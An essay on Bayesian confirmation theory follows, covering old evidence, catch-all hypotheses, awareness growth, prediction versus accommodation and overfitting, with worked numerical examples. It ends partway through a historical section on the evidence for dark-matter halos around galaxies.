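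But the inspector starts to suspect that the strips themselves were contaminated, which would have made all five turn positive whatever was in the food. Her suspicion is reasonable, and the five results seem like good evidence for it. However, her credences in a safe and an unsafe kitchen added to 1, which left 0 for anything else. Since 0 multiplied by any Bayes factor is 0, no evidence could make her believe that the strips were contaminated.

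Hutter's universal prior would avoid this, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, but nobody can compute it.

### Keeping some credence in reserve

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their solution open-minded Bayesianism. A person reserves some credence for a catch-all, which covers the theories not yet formulated, as Abner Shimony suggested in 1970. When someone proposes a new theory, the person splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, which Earman called "shaving off" the theory. The person then works out how probable the new theory makes all the past evidence and applies Bayes's theorem as if the theory had been there from the start.

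If the inspector gives the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated the same prior as each of her hypotheses about the kitchen, contamination ends up 3,125 times as probable as an unsafe kitchen. An unsafe kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as a safe one.

In a simpler example, suppose an old theory has a prior of 0.9 and the catch-all has 0.1. Someone then proposes a new theory and gives it 0.01 from the catch-all, which leaves the catch-all with 0.09. Everyone already knows E, which was very improbable on the old theory.

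| | Prior | Probability of E | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old theory | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| New theory | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Remainder of the catch-all | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The posteriors come from

P(E) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.0199

P(new theory|E) = 0.01 / 0.0199 = 0.50

Wenmackers and Romeijn would object to the table giving the catch-all a definite prior and likelihood, because the catch-all has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses". The choice of likelihood makes a large difference to the new theory's final probability, which would be just above 0.9 if the unknown theories still in the catch-all all ruled E out, and about 0.1 if they all made E certain. In either case, E raises the new theory's probability, and the new theory ends up about 11 times as probable as the old one, because comparing two named theories doesn't require the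 catch-all.

The example also shows how a theory can lose support without any new data. Before anyone thought of the new theory, a scientist might have guessed that the catch-all as a whole gave E a probability of 0.1. The old theory would then have had a credence of 0.0009/0.0109, or about 0.083, after E. The new theory, once proposed, takes up a tenth of the catch-all's probability and makes E certain. This raises the likelihood of the whole catch-all to 0.19 and lowers the old theory's credence to 0.045. Wenmackers and Romeijn quote the philosopher William Talbott, who calls such a loss of support "erosion" and says that conditionalization can't explain it.

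Earman worried that the catch-all, the probability reserved for theories not yet invented, would run out. A catch-all of 0.1 can give only ten new theories a prior of 0.01 each, so priors would have to shrink as more theories were invented. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this can't happen if the catch-all has no definite value, and that a humble person may think of its value as extremely close to 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, find it unclear what an indefinite probability means. If the catch-all has no definite value, it may not limit a new theory's prior at all.

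### Using the evidence twice

The new theory's credence of 0.50 already takes E into account. Suppose a colleague hears that the theory is about as likely as not, takes this as its prior, and then notices that it explains E. Applying E again gives

0.5025 × 1 / (0.5025 × 1 + 0.4523 × 0.1 + 0.0452 × 0.001) = 0.92

The colleague is now much too confident in the new theory. E should favour it over the old one by a factor of 1,000, but the colleague has used E twice, which makes the factor a million.

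This mistake is easy to avoid when the prior of 0.01 is written down. But scientists rarely write down such a number, and often they thought of the theory only because E puzzled them. By the time they can ask how plausible the theory was initially, they know that it accounts for E, and it may seem plausible for that reason. They need to set E aside when judging the theory's initial plausibility, and it is hard to be sure that they have. Sterkenburg and de Heide mention this objection to setting priors afterwards and trace it to Earman.

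Checking the mathematics won't reveal the mistake. Someone who wants to end up 90 per cent confident in the new theory can say that it deserved a prior of about 0.05 instead of 0.01, and every later step of the calculation will be correct.

Howson similarly argues that open-minded Bayesianism is practically the same as the counterfactual method, and equally ad hoc. In his view, it reverse-engineers the priors and treats E as uncertain for someone who already knows E, even though it is meant to describe that person's rational degrees of belief. He concludes that it does not solve the historical problem of old evidence.

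Wenmackers and Romeijn had already defended setting priors afterwards. They accept that this resembles using counterfactual credences, but say that people can base the prior on frequencies or other objective information even though they can't unlearn the evidence. Their remark about reverse-engineering concerns only the "silent" version of their proposal, which leaves out the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on one of the formulated theories being true. In that version, a person may choose the new theory's posterior directly and work back to a prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn think this allows too much freedom, since it is unclear whether the old evidence then has any effect. They recommend a hybrid, in which the person ignores the catch-all most of the time but must take each new theory's prior from it.

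This answers the charge as Howson words it, but a person who chooses the prior first may still base it on E. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that in the silent version, choosing the prior gives the same result as choosing the posterior, because each determines the other unless the theory had ruled out the evidence. Whether the prior is independent of E therefore depends on the person's reason for choosing it.

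The inspector could find a good reason in the manufacturer's records. Suppose they show that one batch of strips in a thousand is contaminated. If she divides the rest of her credence equally between a safe and an unsafe kitchen, contaminated strips end up about 6 times as probable as an unsafe kitchen, rather than 3,125 times. She didn't use her five results to get the one-in-a-thousand figure, so she has used them only once.

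Physicists have no such records for theories of gravity. They can still ask what they would think of a theory's simplicity, or its fit with the rest of physics, if they set E aside. This is the counterfactual method again, so Howson is right that the two are close. They are less close in the inspector's case, because she had credences about the kitchen before she tested the food and has to reconstruct only the prior of the new hypothesis. No physicist in 1915 had credences left over from before the discovery of Mercury's anomaly, so for general relativity physicists have to reconstruct almost everything.

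Sterkenburg and de Heide found another problem with applying old evidence to new theories. If one of an ordinary Bayesian's hypotheses is true, the Bayesian's predictions will, with probability 1, come to match those of the true hypothesis. They proved that open-minded Bayesians lose this guarantee if people can keep proposing false hypotheses forever.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and someone is already considering the hypothesis that it does. After ten tosses, a colleague proposes that the coin had to produce exactly those results and that the next toss will be tails. The past tosses have a probability of 1 under the colleague's hypothesis, but a typical sequence has a probability of only about 0.04 under the true one. A prior of 1 in 200 is therefore enough to give the colleague's hypothesis a posterior above 1 in 10. If the colleague replaces each failed hypothesis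 with a new one of the same kind, the person may keep overestimating the chance of tails.

Their remedy limits the total prior available for new hypotheses. It also treats each new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability that the person gave them at the time, so those data neither raise nor lower the hypothesis's probability. This restores the guarantee, but it has a serious drawback for anyone who hoped to solve Glymour's problem, because old evidence can then never confirm a new theory.

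### Do old comparisons survive?

When the inspector thought of contaminated strips, she didn't change her mind about how an unsafe kitchen compared with a safe one. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call the general rule "reverse Bayesianism". If A and B are incompatible claims that a person was already considering, and P⁺ represents the person's credences after becoming aware of something new, then

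P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Statisticians follow this rule when they add a model to a set they have already compared. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the procedure "the art of extending the conversation". *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes it and stresses that the ratios among the earlier models don't change.

The rule doesn't hold for every kind of claim, as Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less probable relative to friendship, and changing your mind in this way seems perfectly rational.

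In their example from physics, nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had never considered special relativity. Once physicists became aware of the theory, they had reason to change their relative confidence in the possible answers.

A defender of the rule could say that the person in such a case first becomes aware of the new possibility, without changing any ratios, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this learning would be odd, spontaneous and hard to justify.

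They accept that the rule may be defensible for mutually incompatible theories, the case Wenmackers and Romeijn discuss. A surprise party is different because it is compatible with friendship and makes friendship more likely. A new theory that rivals both old ones can take its prior from the catch-all without changing their relative probabilities. So these counterexamples limit the rule but don't undermine the calculation for the inspector.

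Mahtani (2021), *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a pair of examples that are harder to deal with. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Until then, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each had a probability of 0.5. If both keep their old ratio to "the landlord is singing", they must stay equal, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero. The natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let "a tenant is singing" become more probable, for example by giving each of the three people a probability of one third.

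In Mahtani's other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should each stay at 0.5, so Stonehenge's probability must come out of the lion's. The two examples have the same logical structure, with the lion in place of Bob and tails in place of "a tenant". But we should preserve the ratio between the probabilities that the landlord and Bob are in the shower, and not the ratio between the probabilities of heads and the lion. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can give the right answer in both examples.

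This matters for scientific theories because a new theory may be either a rival to an old one or a new version of it. A new version's prior should come out of the old theory's 0.9, just as Stonehenge's probability comes out of the probability of tails, while a rival's prior should come out of the catch-all. We have to decide whether the theory is a version or a rival before applying the rule, and that may not be obvious for a modified theory of gravity.

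Mahtani suggests that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. If you visited Bob's flat for the first time and it looked shared, meeting another tenant would hardly surprise you, but it would astonish you if you had often stayed there and knew the flat well. This difference suggests that you already had something like a credence that another tenant lived there, so ordinary conditionalization might explain how your beliefs change. The account is plausible for familiar things like tenants and coins, but Mahtani allows that radically new concepts may be an exception. Astronomers in 1890 probably didn't have even an unconscious opinion about curved spacetime.

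### Can orthodox Bayesians already cope?

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that Bayesians don't need a new theory to deal with new possibilities. Orthodox Bayesians already hold that anyone with a credence in a claim must also have one in its negation. Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems must therefore have a credence in its being neither. They need this catch-all even if they never think of another kind of book. If they later think of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else".

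The usual objection is that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a claim with no specific content. De Canson replies that we often know something useful about such claims. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it may well be neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that the true theory is one that nobody has formulated. Precisely stated hypotheses can be just as difficult. Someone with no training in physics may have no idea how probable supersymmetry is.

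This is a good defence of giving the catch-all a prior, such as the 0.1 in the table, but it helps less with the likelihood. A physicist may conclude from the failure of past theories that the true theory of gravity is still unknown, but that failure gives little indication of whether the true theory would account for Mercury's orbit.

De Canson also separates how to represent a new possibility from how credences should change when someone thinks of it, and addresses only the first. If splitting the catch-all left every old credence unchanged, the old theory in the example would stay at 0.083 when the new one appeared, and its support would not decrease. The split requires the credences in the new theory and the remainder to add up to 0.1, but it doesn't determine how much the new theory should get. A scientist who already knows E still has to decide, without relying on E, whether that share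 should be 0.01 or 0.05.

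## Whether evidence used to build a theory can support it

Judging a theory's prior without relying on E is hardest when the theory was built to account for E. Some philosophers hold that E can't support such a theory at all. Unlike Glymour's, their complaint is about how theorists used the evidence, not when they learned it.

Einstein knew about Mercury's anomaly for years but did not build general relativity on it, whereas Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from the irregularities of Uranus. Despite this difference, Glymour's derivation gives the same result for both cases because the evidence was certain in each.

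Barnes (2009) argues in *Postlude on old evidence* that known facts plainly can support a theory, as they did with Mendeleev's periodic law. He therefore thinks the derivation proves too much, although it seems at first to vindicate the view that only predictions count.

### From the date of the evidence to its use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, long before Bayesian philosophy of science. William Whewell argued that a theory that predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists.

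Karl Popper argued that a confirmation should count only if it results from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory. He distrusted psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history because their followers could explain any event after it had happened. But he thought that even a theory's success in such tests justifies accepting it only tentatively and does not make it probable.

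Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. Scientists keep the central claims of a programme and adjust the assumptions around them to deal with difficulties. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact and some of these predictions come true. Lakatos dismissed probabilistic accounts of science, but Hartmann (2024) notes in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* that two of Lakatos's students, Howson and Urbach, became leading Bayesians.

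Popper and Lakatos both required a novel fact to be unknown, or contrary to expectation, when the theory appeared. This requirement, called temporal novelty, makes the support for a theory depend on when people happened to notice the evidence. Mercury's anomaly would not support general relativity, because astronomers noticed it in 1859, but it would have strongly supported the theory if they had first noticed it in 1916, even though the theory and the orbit are the same in both cases.

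In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a different definition, under which a fact is novel unless it was among the problems the theorist was trying to solve. He gave Mercury's orbit as an example because, he argued, Einstein did not use the anomaly to construct general relativity. Michael Gardner later noticed that the example doesn't fit the definition, since Mercury's orbit was arguably one of the problems Einstein was trying to solve, even if he didn't use it to build the theory. Philosophers now usually work with the idea behind the example, called use novelty, which requires only that the theorist did not build the theory to fit the fact.

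Use novelty gives the right answer for Mercury's orbit, but it seems to make the strength of evidence depend on the theorist's private thoughts. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions have no obvious bearing on whether the theory deserves belief. If Einstein's notebooks revealed that he had adjusted an equation to fit Mercury's orbit, but he could have derived the same equation without doing so, it would be strange to conclude that the orbit had never supported general relativity.

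John Worrall avoids this objection by asking whether anyone needed the fact to arrive at the theory, whether or not the theorist used it. He divides a theory into a core and a set of more specific claims. The core often contains free parameters, quantities whose values it does not determine. For instance, the wave theory of light does not by itself determine the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate the wavelength by passing the light through two slits and measuring the pattern of bright and dark bands. These measurements support a particular wavelength if light is a wave, but they do not support the claim that light is a wave. If the calculated wavelength then leads to a correct prediction about light passing through one slit, that result supports both the wave theory and the calculated wavelength.

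Worrall also accepts evidence that follows from a theory's core idea without any fitting. In Copernicus's system, planets must sometimes appear to move backwards because we watch them from a moving Earth. Ptolemaic astronomers could reproduce this motion only by adding smaller circles to the planets' orbits and adjusting them. So the backward motion supported Copernicus's core idea but not Ptolemy's, although astronomers had known about it since antiquity.

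Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation* quotes Worrall's argument that, without some restriction of this kind, evidence could never favour one core idea over another, because people can fit any core idea into a system with the right consequences.

### A model with one free parameter

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A model has one free parameter, a whole number from 1 to 10, and each value predicts a different outcome with certainty. Before the experiment, the ten values are equally probable. A rival theory gives every outcome a probability of 1/10, and the model and the rival each have a prior probability of 0.5. The experiment produces outcome 7.

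| | Prior | Probability of outcome 7 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with parameter 7 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model with any other value | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Model as a whole | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rival | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The likelihood of the whole model is an average over its ten values:

P(outcome 7|model) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

The rival's likelihood is the same, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the model as a whole gains no support. The version with parameter 7 becomes ten times as probable as before, but only because the probability of the other nine versions shifts to it. This version made the outcome certain, while the rival gave it only one chance in ten, but the version started with a tenth of the rival's prior probability, which exactly cancels that advantage. An astronomer who chooses the mass of a galaxy's halo to match the galaxy's rotation is fitting a parameter in much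 the same way.

Suppose the parameter also determines the outcome of a second experiment, which has ten possible outcomes, one for each value. With the parameter fixed at 7, the model must predict outcome 3. The rival still gives each outcome a probability of 1/10, whatever happened in the first experiment. If the second experiment produces outcome 3, the Bayes factor is 10 and the probability of the model rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Any other outcome refutes the model.

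The order of the experiments doesn't matter, since we could use the second result to set the parameter and the first to test it. Nor does it matter whether the theorist knows both results before choosing the value. There are 100 possible pairs of outcomes, and the model can match only ten of them. The probability of the observed pair is therefore 1/10 on the model and 1/100 on the rival, which gives the same Bayes factor of 10. A strict ban on counting evidence that the theorist used would deny the model this support if the theorist had looked at both results first.

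### Can fitted evidence ever support a theory?

Some philosophers hold that evidence used to build a theory can never support it. Ronald Giere argued that if scientists build known facts into a hypothesis, those facts could not have refuted it and so can't be evidence for it. Howson replied that a hypothesis has the same content however someone arrived at it, and a fact either refutes it or doesn't. Only the experiment's result could have been different, and a different result would have refuted the same hypothesis.

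Deborah Mayo finds an ambiguity in Giere's argument. Suppose a teacher calculates a class's average test score and hypothesizes that the average is that number. The procedure guarantees a fit whatever the scores are, but it doesn't guarantee a fit whether or not the hypothesis is true, because a false hypothesis about the average would not fit the scores. The scores therefore establish the hypothesis as firmly as any evidence could, even though the teacher derived it from them.

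Howson has a similar example involving an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, replacing it each time, gets 300 black ones, and then proposes that between 27 and 33 per cent of the tickets are black. If all proportions were equally probable beforehand, this hypothesis had a prior probability of 0.06, and the draws raise it to about 0.96. But they don't support the assumption that the draws were random, which the person had to accept already. The example agrees with Worrall's distinction but refutes the claim that evidence never supports a hypothesis built to fit it.

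The ten-value model as a whole gained no support because the example was symmetrical. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl 2013) gives two ways that data used to set a parameter can also support the general model. First, the model may fit the data better on average than its rival. If the ten values predicted only outcomes 6 to 10, with two values for each outcome, the model would give outcome 7 a probability of 0.2 and the Bayes factor would be 2.

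Second, we may already have had reason to expect the value that fits. If independent measurements had given the value 7 a probability of 0.4, outcome 7 would favour the model by a factor of 4, but if that probability were 0.02, the same outcome would count against the model by a factor of 5. As with the prior of a new theory, these probabilities must not depend on the outcome.

Steele and Werndl dispute the claim, common among climate scientists, that agreement with data used to adjust a model can't increase confidence in it. One of their examples is a 2002 study by Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann, who compared two kinds of climate model with temperature records. One kind included both natural and human influences on the climate, and the other only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann used the records to estimate how strongly aerosols, small particles in the atmosphere, cool the Earth. The versions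 that fitted best all included natural influences. Steele and Werndl argue that the same records therefore legitimately set the aerosol parameter and supported the models with natural influences over those without.

Worrall's reply is that only some of the data set the parameters in such cases, and the rest test the model. This works if the data are exact. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, compare two formulas, z = ax + by + c and z = dx + ey² + f, each with three free parameters. Three measurements are enough to determine all the parameters, and both formulas fit them perfectly:

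| x | y | Measured z | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 11.14 |

The fourth measurement refutes the second formula. Given suitably equal priors, the two formulas are equally probable after the first three measurements, and only the fourth distinguishes them, as Worrall's rule requires.

Real measurements contain errors, however, so no finite set of them determines the parameters exactly. Each new measurement changes the estimates a little and also bears on which formula is better. So there is no point at which fitting ends and testing begins, and reserving some of the data for testing wastes information about the parameters. It is still a mistake to multiply the odds twice by the Bayes factor for a single result, as the colleague in the earlier example did.

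Gerhard Schurz offers a more charitable reading of Worrall, which Steele and Werndl also discuss. In the examples that motivate Worrall's rule, theorists could have fitted the theory's core equally well to any possible data, so the fit is no evidence for the core. If they could not have fitted it to some possible data, a successful fit does support it. This seems the best version of the rule, and a Bayesian can accept it because it depends on likelihoods, not on how the theorist developed the theory.

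### What the history of a theory can tell us

John Maynard Keynes thought that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and this reason makes the hypothesis more probable. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data does not make it more probable.

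Howson gives a Bayesian version of this argument. Suppose we add a third theory to the ten-value model and its rival, and it predicts outcome 7 without any free parameter. If all three have a prior of 1/3, outcome 7 raises the third theory to 0.83 and lowers the other two to 0.083 each. The third theory is then ten times as probable as the fitted version of the model. Both made the outcome certain, so the difference comes entirely from their priors, as the fitted version began with only a tenth of the model's 1/3. The calculation doesn't depend on when anyone proposed the third theory or what they knew at the time.

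*Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2022) discusses a test case from Carl Hempel. Johann Balmer studied the lines that physicists had measured in hydrogen's spectrum and found a formula for their wavelengths. The formula also gave the wavelengths of other lines, which Balmer didn't know about. Hempel asked whether those lines would have supported the formula as strongly if Balmer had included them in his original data. Keynes and Howson say they would, provided the formula and its prior probability stay the same.

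Patrick Maher devised an example that seems to show the opposite. One person watches 99 coin tosses, which produce an irregular sequence of heads and tails, then recites the sequence and predicts heads on toss 100. Another person predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 predictions prove correct. We would trust the second person's prediction for toss 100 far more, although the hypothesis and the 99 observed results are the same in both cases.

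Maher's explanation is that the second person's method is more likely to be reliable. Someone guessing has one chance in 2⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹, of getting 99 tosses right. Even if we had thought there was only one chance in a billion that the second person had a reliable way of predicting the tosses, the odds would now be about 6 × 10²⁰ to 1 that they did. The first person's recital gives us no evidence of a reliable method. The history therefore matters here as further evidence, which we need because we can't see why the hypothesis should be true.

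Marc Lange changes the example so that heads and tails alternate for all 99 tosses. Both people now expect the pattern to continue, and we trust them almost equally. The pattern itself is a reason to expect the next result, so we no longer need the second person's success as evidence that something connects the tosses.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify another hidden fact that prediction can reveal. Measurements contain random errors, so a curve that passes very close to every data point has probably matched the errors as well as the underlying pattern. This is overfitting, and it makes later predictions worse. Hitchcock and Sober use a measure by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

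score = log P(data|best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the best straight line has a log-likelihood of −20 and two parameters, while a more flexible curve has a log-likelihood of −16 and eight parameters. The curve fits better, but the line has the higher score, −22 against −24.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing some of the data, then accurately predicts the rest. Annie proposes hers after seeing all of it. If we can examine both theories and compute their scores, we have no further reason to care who predicted what. But if we don't know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit the data she started with. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that fitting a theory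 to known data is a defective method only when it lacks protection against overfitting.

We can guard against overfitting using only old evidence. In cross-validation, we leave out one data point, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the missing point, then repeat this for every point. Steele and Werndl illustrate the method with six measurements of a quantity z and two formulas, one that uses both x and y and one that uses only x. By ordinary least squares, the formula with both variables fits all six points slightly better. However, it misses the left-out points by about 10 on average, compared with about 8 for the simpler formula, which shows that it overfits the data.

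Overfitting is a worry for theories with many parameters, particularly when outsiders can't tell how many alternatives the theorists tried before choosing one. It is not a serious worry with Mercury, because Einstein's formula had no adjustable parameters.

### When to trust the person who made the prediction

According to *The Paradox of Predictivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Barnes's central idea is that evaluators should consider whether other people endorse a hypothesis. A physicist who can't check a colleague's reasoning, for example, may reasonably be influenced by the colleague's confidence. If that confidence in a theory doesn't rely on observations of some consequence N, and N turns out to be true, Barnes counts N as a novel success, regardless of how anyone first thought of the theory.

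One reason for his view is that people who fit theories to known data may exaggerate how good those theories are, perhaps because others expect them to endorse something. But Barnes argues that predictors can deserve more trust even when everyone is honest and reasons well. A predictor must have background beliefs that make the theory seem probable without N. If N then turns out to be true, it supports those beliefs as well as the theory.

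For example, suppose we think there is an even chance that a scientist's background beliefs are sound. If they are, the scientist's predictions come true 90 per cent of the time, and if not, 10 per cent of the time. After one successful prediction, the probability that the beliefs are sound rises to 0.9, so the next prediction has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of coming true. If the scientist had instead fitted a theory to the same result, we would have no new evidence that the beliefs are sound, and the probability for the next prediction would still be 0.5.

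By Barnes's standard, Mercury's orbit seems to count as a novel success for Einstein, who had reasons for his new field equations before he calculated it. The case is not clear-cut, though, because his previous theory's poor result for Mercury had helped turn him against that theory. Whether the success counts as novel also matters less to a physicist who can follow the equations and judge Einstein's reasons directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger White thinks novel success keeps some advantage even then, because scientists are never completely sure how reliable their own methods and standards are. That is plausible, but the advantage should shrink as they learn more about the theory and the reasons for it.

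Knowing the history can also favour a scientist who fitted a theory to existing data. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2021) argues that such data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. A researcher who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to find it, while someone who collected the data before the theory existed could not have slanted them towards it.

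### The defendant and the DNA report

Julia Mortera and William Thompson examine both dangers in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows between hypotheses and pieces of evidence show which probabilities depend on which others. Their invented case closely follows a real one in California. A drug dealer is stabbed in a park, and police arrest a man running away with the victim's blood on his clothes. The man says he saw "a huge Samoan guy" commit the murder. DNA from another bloodstain matches neither him nor the victim, and its profile is about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than from someone in the other populations considered.

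Mortera and Thompson start with an even chance that the defendant is guilty. The blood, his running away, his silence when questioned and a witness who saw nobody else bring the probability to 97 per cent. It then falls to 36 per cent if he hadn't seen the DNA report when he described the killer, but is over 90 per cent if he had.

A guilty man who hadn't seen the report would have little reason to name a Samoan, since Samoans make up only about 1 per cent of the local population. Mortera and Thompson put the probability that he would name one at 5 per cent, allowing for stereotypes. The DNA would then agree with his lie only by a remarkable coincidence. A guilty man who had seen the report would be certain to name a Samoan, so his statement would add almost nothing to the DNA evidence.

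The statement comes before the DNA report in the first sequence and after it in the second. Each sequence therefore has one piece of old evidence and one piece of new evidence, so a general rule that new evidence is stronger can't explain the difference. The order matters because it changes how probable the statement is if he is guilty. It doesn't matter for the blood on his clothes, because the probability of finding the blood doesn't depend on when anyone thought of a theory. The percentages are based on the authors' own judgments, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values.

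They conclude that there is no general rule in favour of new or old evidence. New evidence may be worse if researchers who know the theory let it influence what they record, and old evidence may be worse if theorists search through it until they find something that looks significant. If a researcher tests 20 foods that have no effect on digestion, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to have one, the chance of at least one false discovery is 64 per cent. Readers will overestimate the evidence if the report mentions only the food that appeared to have an effect.

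The difficulty in that case is that the researcher did not report all 20 tests, not that they knew the data before forming the hypothesis. Disclosing all of them would have let readers allow for the search. A researcher who predicted 20 separate effects in advance and reported only the successful prediction would mislead readers just as badly.

### What a designed theory can still gain

Sprenger ends his discussion of old evidence with a remark about theories that somebody designed to explain E. In such a case, he writes, R, the claim that H entails or explains E, is already certain given E, so

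P(H|E & R) = P(H|E)

Learning R therefore can't confirm H, but on his account a surprising discovery of R can raise the credence in H, as his theorem describes. He adds that we would not speak of proper confirmation for the designed theory.

The equation shows that R adds nothing once we have taken E into account, but it doesn't show that P(H|E) equals P(H). In the ten-value example, the person who sets the parameter to 7 already knows that this version entails outcome 7, so R tells them nothing new. Yet the outcome raises the probability of that version from 0.05 to 0.5. In Howson's urn example, the person also chooses a range around the observed proportion, and the draws still raise the probability of that range from 0.06 to 0.96.

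E can therefore support a designed theory even when R can't. How much support it gives depends on which claim we mean by H. Outcome 7 supports the version of the model with parameter 7, but not the model as a whole. If H is the whole model, Eells was right that E doesn't confirm it, but this is because the model's average likelihood equals its rival's, not because someone designed a version of it to fit.

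Even R may not be quite as empty as Sprenger suggests. A theorist may not know in advance whether any version of a model can fit the evidence. Suppose someone already knows the outcomes of both experiments but has not worked out which pairs of outcomes the ten-value model can produce. Some value of the parameter must fit both outcomes if the model is true, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that one will if the model is false. Finding a value that fits both therefore raises the model's probability from 0.5 to 0.91, with no new observations. Although the finished version was bound to entail the evidence, the theorist could not be sure beforehand that such a version was possible.

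This also helps to distinguish Le Verrier's two planets. He designed both hypotheses to fit known anomalies, so it was no surprise that they did. But the irregularities of Uranus were recorded in many positions over many years, and a single unseen planet could not have produced every possible pattern. The anomaly of Mercury was essentially one number, which he could match with a small planet closer to Mercury or one of a different mass further away. The fit with Uranus was therefore better evidence for an unseen planet than the fit with Mercury was. Astronomers could also use each hypothesis to decide where to look, and their telescope searches provided evidence that Le Verrier had not used.

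## The 1974 case for massive halos around galaxies

Le Verrier explained unexpected motions in the solar system by proposing planets nobody had seen. Astronomers later faced a similar problem with galaxies, which seemed to move as if they contained far more matter than telescopes showed. In 1974 two groups, one in Princeton and one in Soviet Estonia, argued that every giant galaxy sits inside a massive unseen halo, which the Estonians called a corona. Nearly all their evidence came from measurements other astronomers had already published.

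### Galaxies that move too fast for their clusters

In 1933 the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky studied the speeds of galaxies in the Coma cluster. The faster the galaxies in a cluster move, the more gravity it takes to hold them together. If a cluster is neither expanding nor collapsing, the virial theorem gives its mass as roughly

M = v²R/G

where v is the typical speed of the galaxies, R is the size of the cluster and G is the gravitational constant. Zwicky got more than ten times the combined mass of the visible galaxies, according to Einasto, in *Dark Matter*, a history by the astronomer who led the Estonian group. Sinclair Smith found a similar discrepancy in the Virgo cluster in 1936.

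Zwicky may have been less surprised than most histories suggest. Beyne and Marinoni (2026), in *Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology*, argue that he set out to find an excess of about this size. They also point out that astronomers already used the term "dark matter" for ordinary matter too faint to see.

The problem attracted little debate until the late 1950s, when new surveys found more clusters like Coma. In 1958 the Soviet-Armenian astrophysicist Viktor Ambartsumian proposed that clusters are flying apart. The virial theorem would then not apply, and the galaxies could move fast without extra mass. But such clusters would last between 10 million and a billion years, so most of them should have dissolved long ago. Unseen mass seemed no better, and the organisers of a 1961 conference called it "distasteful" to think that astronomers had based their theories on less than 1 per cent of the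 matter that exists.

De Swart, Bertone and van Dongen (2017), in *How Dark Matter Came to Matter*, list many other explanations that astronomers were still discussing around 1970, including hot gas, dwarf galaxies, black holes, neutrinos with mass, a different law of gravity, galaxies that didn't belong to the clusters, and errors. By 1973, then, astronomers knew the discrepancy well but did not agree on what caused it.

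### What a flat rotation curve implies

Gas clouds orbiting in the outskirts of a galaxy offer another way to measure its mass. A cloud on a circular orbit of radius r needs an inward acceleration of v²/r, and gravity supplies GM/r², where M is the mass inside the orbit. Setting these equal gives

v² = GM/r, or M = v²r/G

The formula is exact if the mass is distributed spherically and roughly right for a disc. If nearly all the mass lies near the centre, M stops growing and v falls in proportion to 1/√r, as the speeds of the planets do. If v stays the same as r increases, M must grow in proportion to r.

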